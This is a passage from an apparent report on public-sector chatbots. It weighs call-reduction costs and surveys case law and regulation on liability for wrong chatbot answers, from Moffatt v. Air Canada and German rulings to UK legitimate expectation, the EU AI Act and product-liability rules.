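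Those rates look achievable, but HMRC's figures don't show whether rewriting pages would reach them. Editing a page does nothing for people who can't find it, and a page that many people read may cause few calls. The best pages to rewrite are those people read shortly before ringing. In HMRC's 2022 survey, 69% of individuals who had used both the telephone and online services said they had called because they couldn't resolve their issue online. HMRC could rewrite a random half of the pages that lead to the most calls, then compare call numbers between the two halves. Any improvement would also help a chatbot that draws on those pages.

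Neither better pages nor a chatbot would prevent calls caused by faults in the service. HMRC estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 resulted from its own failures and delays, customers chasing progress, or customers' mistakes. Fixing the process may be cheaper in such cases. The Canada Revenue Agency expected to avoid about 300,000 calls a year by letting people who were locked out of their online accounts register again without calling. At £6 a call, that would save £1.8 million, more than the hypothetical chatbot's fixed cost.

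## Legal responsibility for a wrong answer

An organisation whose wrong answer costs somebody money may have to compensate them. Courts in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for their chatbots' answers. Public bodies often face much less legal risk, as they did long before chatbots existed.

### Air Canada's chatbot and its own web page

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares on November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that correctly ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied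 for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| A duty of care | Air Canada owed one to its customer |
| An untrue or misleading statement | The page contradicted the chatbot, and an employee had admitted its "misleading words" |
| Carelessness | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
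| Reasonable reliance | A customer couldn't know that one part of the site was right and another wrong |
| Loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. The airline also pointed to a page with the correct information, but didn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one against the other. Finally, the airline relied on contract terms that it didn't provide.

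Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Based on the decision's own figures for fares and taxes, the damages should have been C$670.88, but two addition errors made them too low.

The ruling is a weak precedent. A small-claims tribunal can't bind other courts, neither side appears to have had a lawyer, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence alone. Air Canada might have had a defence if the tribunal had seen the contract. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially.

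*Moffatt v. Air Canada* may not concern generated text. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably scripted. Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

### Later rulings on generated answers

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany has since heard a similar defence from a company whose chatbot made up its answers. On May 12, 2026, it ruled against the company, a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In reply to three questions about the doctors' qualifications, the chatbot gave them three different specialist titles. The doctors held none of them, and two of the titles don't exist. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put the judgment online.

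The clinic said its supplier had built the chatbot on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, none of which contained the false claim. The court held the clinic liable anyway, because it had chosen to run the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, the clinic easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a specialist. The judges thought it could have done so before launch.

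The clinic also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The judges knew of no evidence for this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more, because they expect machines to make fewer errors than humans.

The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. It awarded no damages and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel reads the ruling as placing the risk of hallucination on whoever puts a chatbot on their site, at least under unfair-competition law. That law covers commercial conduct, so it would not normally apply to a tax office explaining tax.

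Two weeks later, a regional court in Munich granted two publishers an interim injunction against Google. Its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, had wrongly linked them to subscription scams. German law treats ordinary search results as other people's content, which a search engine must act on only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court refused to extend that protection to the summaries, which made claims found on none of the linked pages (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists related German decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg. The publishers had not asked the question themselves, so a charity that an official chatbot wrongly called fraudulent might also bring a claim.

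The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, according to Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. Sixth Tone reported that the court also classed the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so users must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. Liang adds that clear warnings and safeguards such as RAG have helped Chinese companies defend against these claims.

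The results can be reconciled because the Chinese company ran a general-purpose chatbot and had no special knowledge of the university, whereas Air Canada and the clinic were answering questions about themselves. A benefits agency explaining its own rules is more like the airline and the clinic.

No American court appeared to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). But California has passed a law, AB 316, that prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

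### Wrong official advice in the United States

Air Canada was free to honour its chatbot's mistake, but a benefits agency can pay only what the law allows. American courts have long applied this principle against people who relied on incorrect official advice.

In Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill (1947), Idaho farmers told the government insurer's local committee that most of their wheat was reseeded. The committee said the whole crop was insurable, but a regulation excluded reseeded wheat. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the insurer didn't have to pay. The farmers bore the risk of the committee's mistake, even though few farmers would have read the regulation.

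Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990) is closer to a modern benefits question. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked how much he could earn without losing it. A Navy employee told him the old rule and gave him an out-of-date form that repeated it. Richmond took extra work as a bus driver, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice can't entitle anyone to federal money that Congress hasn't authorised. Richmond lost even though the form was static text that officials had approved, and his legal position would have been the same if the answer had come from a chatbot.

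Suing the federal government for damages is hardly easier. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but excludes those arising from misrepresentation.

States and cities have their own rules, and New York's are also strict. In Parkview Associates v. City of New York (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit that its officials had issued by mistake. The developer eventually had to remove 12 storeys. A shopkeeper who refused cash on the MyCity chatbot's advice and was fined would probably have struggled to make the city pay.

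Taxpayers get more generous treatment on penalties, where a static FAQ has a clearer legal status than a chatbot. The Internal Revenue Service announced in 2021 that taxpayers who reasonably relied on one of its FAQs in good faith would have a defence against certain penalties if the FAQ proved wrong, though they would still owe the tax. It also promised to keep dated versions of important FAQs.

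A separate federal law cancels penalties caused by wrong written advice from an IRS officer or employee, if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and supplied accurate information. A chatbot also answers specific questions in writing, but no officer or employee writes its answers, so a court would have to decide whether the law covers them.

### Expectations, negligence and complaints in the UK

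British courts sometimes hold a public body to what it has said, under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In Coughlan (1999), a health authority had promised severely disabled patients a home for life at a particular unit and then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power. But a court won't normally order a public body to do something outside its legal powers. If GOV.UK Chat wrongly told a parent that she qualified for free childcare, she probably couldn't use the doctrine to get it.

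The statement must also be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", a test from a 1989 tax case, MFK Underwriting. Robert Gaines-Cooper tried to hold the tax authority to its booklet on who counts as resident in the UK. In 2011 the Supreme Court accepted that published guidance could create a legitimate expectation, but ruled by four to one that the booklet, read as a whole, didn't promise what he claimed.

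A person who has lost money can instead sue for negligent misstatement, the English counterpart of Moffatt's claim. They must show that the public body took on responsibility for the advice, which is the difficult part. In Welton v North Cornwall (1996), the Court of Appeal found that a council had done so when its inspector told the owners of a guest house to carry out expensive work that was mostly unnecessary. Two years later, in Harris v Evans, the same court rejected a bungee-jump operator's claim over a safety inspector's advice, partly to avoid making inspectors too cautious.

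The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that explains how English law applies to new technology, addressed chatbots in July 2026. According to Freshfields, the taskforce considers liability more likely when an organisation presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, and says any carelessness lies mainly in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. GOV.UK Chat, with its crown logo, seems to be presented as speaking for the government.

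According to Mills & Reeve, the statement is likely to influence judges but isn't binding. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes a lack of English court decisions on statements made by AI. CMS's *UKJT consultation* lists public law as outside the taskforce's remit, so the statement offers little guidance on legitimate expectation.

For most people, a complaint is more realistic than a lawsuit. If the department doesn't resolve it, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can investigate for free and recommend an apology or compensation. The complainant has to prove only that poor administration caused an injustice, not that the department owed them a duty of care.

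The ombudsman can't force the government to pay. In March 2024 it recommended between £1,000 and £2,950 each for women whom the Department for Work and Pensions had told too late about changes to their pension age. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to set up a compensation scheme.

### What changes when nobody wrote the answer

A wrong static page can also make an organisation liable. The courts in Hamm and Munich did not excuse the operators on the ground that nobody had written or approved the false statements. To judge carelessness, a court can look at who checked the sentence on a static page, but for a chatbot it would have to consider the testing, the guardrails and what the operator did about known errors. The Government Digital Service's 90% accuracy score could help either side, because it shows that the service tested carefully and that it knew some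 answers would be flawed.

An answer tailored to one person probably strengthens that person's legal claim. English courts enforce promises more readily when a public body made them to a few identifiable people, as in Coughlan, and a reply about someone's own situation is closer to professional advice than a general page. But under MFK Underwriting, a taxpayer can rely on an answer only if they disclosed all the relevant facts. The person who asked GOV.UK Chat about tax-free childcare on a £99,000 income might fail that test for not mentioning savings interest, even though the chatbot never prompted for it.

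A chatbot's varying replies create a different problem. Everyone who reads a page can point to the same text, but two people who asked MyCity the same question about withholding rent could have got conflicting answers. They would have different claims, and neither could easily show what the city's position was. The clinic's chatbot gave its three false titles on a single day, so an operator that corrects one false statement may still be liable for another.

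Proving what answer a chatbot gave can also be difficult. Moffatt had a screenshot. In Munich, Google disputed that its summaries had appeared as the publishers described, and the court relied on copies attached to emails and a printout of a results page. By then Google was showing different text. Private conversations aren't kept in public web archives, as old versions of government pages often are.

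The public body may have a record of the conversation. In the UK and the EU, people can request the personal data an organisation holds about them, which could include a stored chat, but this won't help if the body has deleted the chat or can't link it to them. In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes. A public body could help with both by letting users download a dated copy of each answer, with the version of the source pages the chatbot used.

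### How far warnings and links help

Source links haven't protected operators so far. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, and the tribunal still found Moffatt's reliance on the answer reasonable. In Munich, Google argued that users could follow its links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges replied that being able to check a statement doesn't remove liability for it, and that Google's AI summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

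An explicit warning may carry more weight. The Munich judges noted that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and how they would have ruled if it had included one remains open. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* advises organisations to tell users that a chatbot is AI-powered and may be wrong. English law has long given effect to some disclaimers. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), the case that established liability for negligent misstatement, the claimant lost because the bank had given its advice "without responsibility".

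Parliament has since limited such notices. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 counts the activities of public authorities as business. Under the Act, a notice can't exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and any other exclusion must be fair. A court might think it unfair for a government to urge people to use a chatbot and then disclaim every answer. The government would find it even harder to argue that the disclaimer was fair if the chatbot contradicted it, as MyCity did when it said people could use it for professional advice.

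Warnings probably do most to weaken a claim based on legitimate expectation. A notice that an answer may be wrong is a relevant qualification, so few chatbot answers could pass the MFK test, while a static page without one might. A warning can therefore protect the public body, but there is little evidence that general warnings help people spot errors.

### The EU's duty to disclose a chatbot

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users learn they are talking to a machine, unless that is already obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty applies whatever the system's risk class. A public body that commissions a chatbot and offers it under its own name can count as the provider.

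The EU postponed several other parts of the Act but left this duty almost untouched, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. The main exception was a separate requirement to mark generated content in a form software can detect, and Mondaq reports that providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The guidelines the European Commission published in July are not binding but should shape enforcement, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

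Article 50 also covers some static text. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An FAQ that a model drafted and an official approved therefore needs no label. Neither rule makes an answer more accurate or compensates anyone who relied on it.

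### When a wrong answer causes injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable, without proof of carelessness, for harm caused by defective products, which expressly include software and AI systems. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who missed a benefit because of a chatbot's wrong answer would get nothing under it.

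The directive could treat generated health advice more strictly than printed advice. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain but mistakenly gave the treatment time as two to five hours, when it should have been two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The European Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the fault was in the information, not the physical paper.

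The new directive still excludes information as such, but a person injured by the same advice from a chatbot could argue that the software was defective. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the software from the information it provides. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive doesn't automatically exempt public bodies. It covers only products supplied in the course of commercial activity, but its preamble includes products made for publicly funded services, even free ones. That would probably cover a hospital's symptom chatbot, though a tax office's chatbot is less certain. The UK's strict-liability rules generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, but the Law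 Commission is reviewing them.

Some health chatbots also need approval as medical devices before anyone can use them. In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, and it does more than store or look up information. A tool that gives a probable diagnosis of gallstones from a person's symptoms usually qualifies, whether it uses a language model or a decision tree, while a page listing the symptoms of gallstones does not. A public body that improves a general health chatbot by adding questions about symptoms could therefore turn it into a regulated device.

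British and American rules also depend largely on intended use. US law exempts some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals, not patients. Regulators judge intention from the maker's instructions and advertising as well as its disclaimers, so a line saying "this is not medical advice" may not be enough to keep a chatbot outside the rules. Tessa, built to help prevent eating disorders, would have been hard to describe as general information. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose usually falls outside the rules, even when people ask it the same questions.
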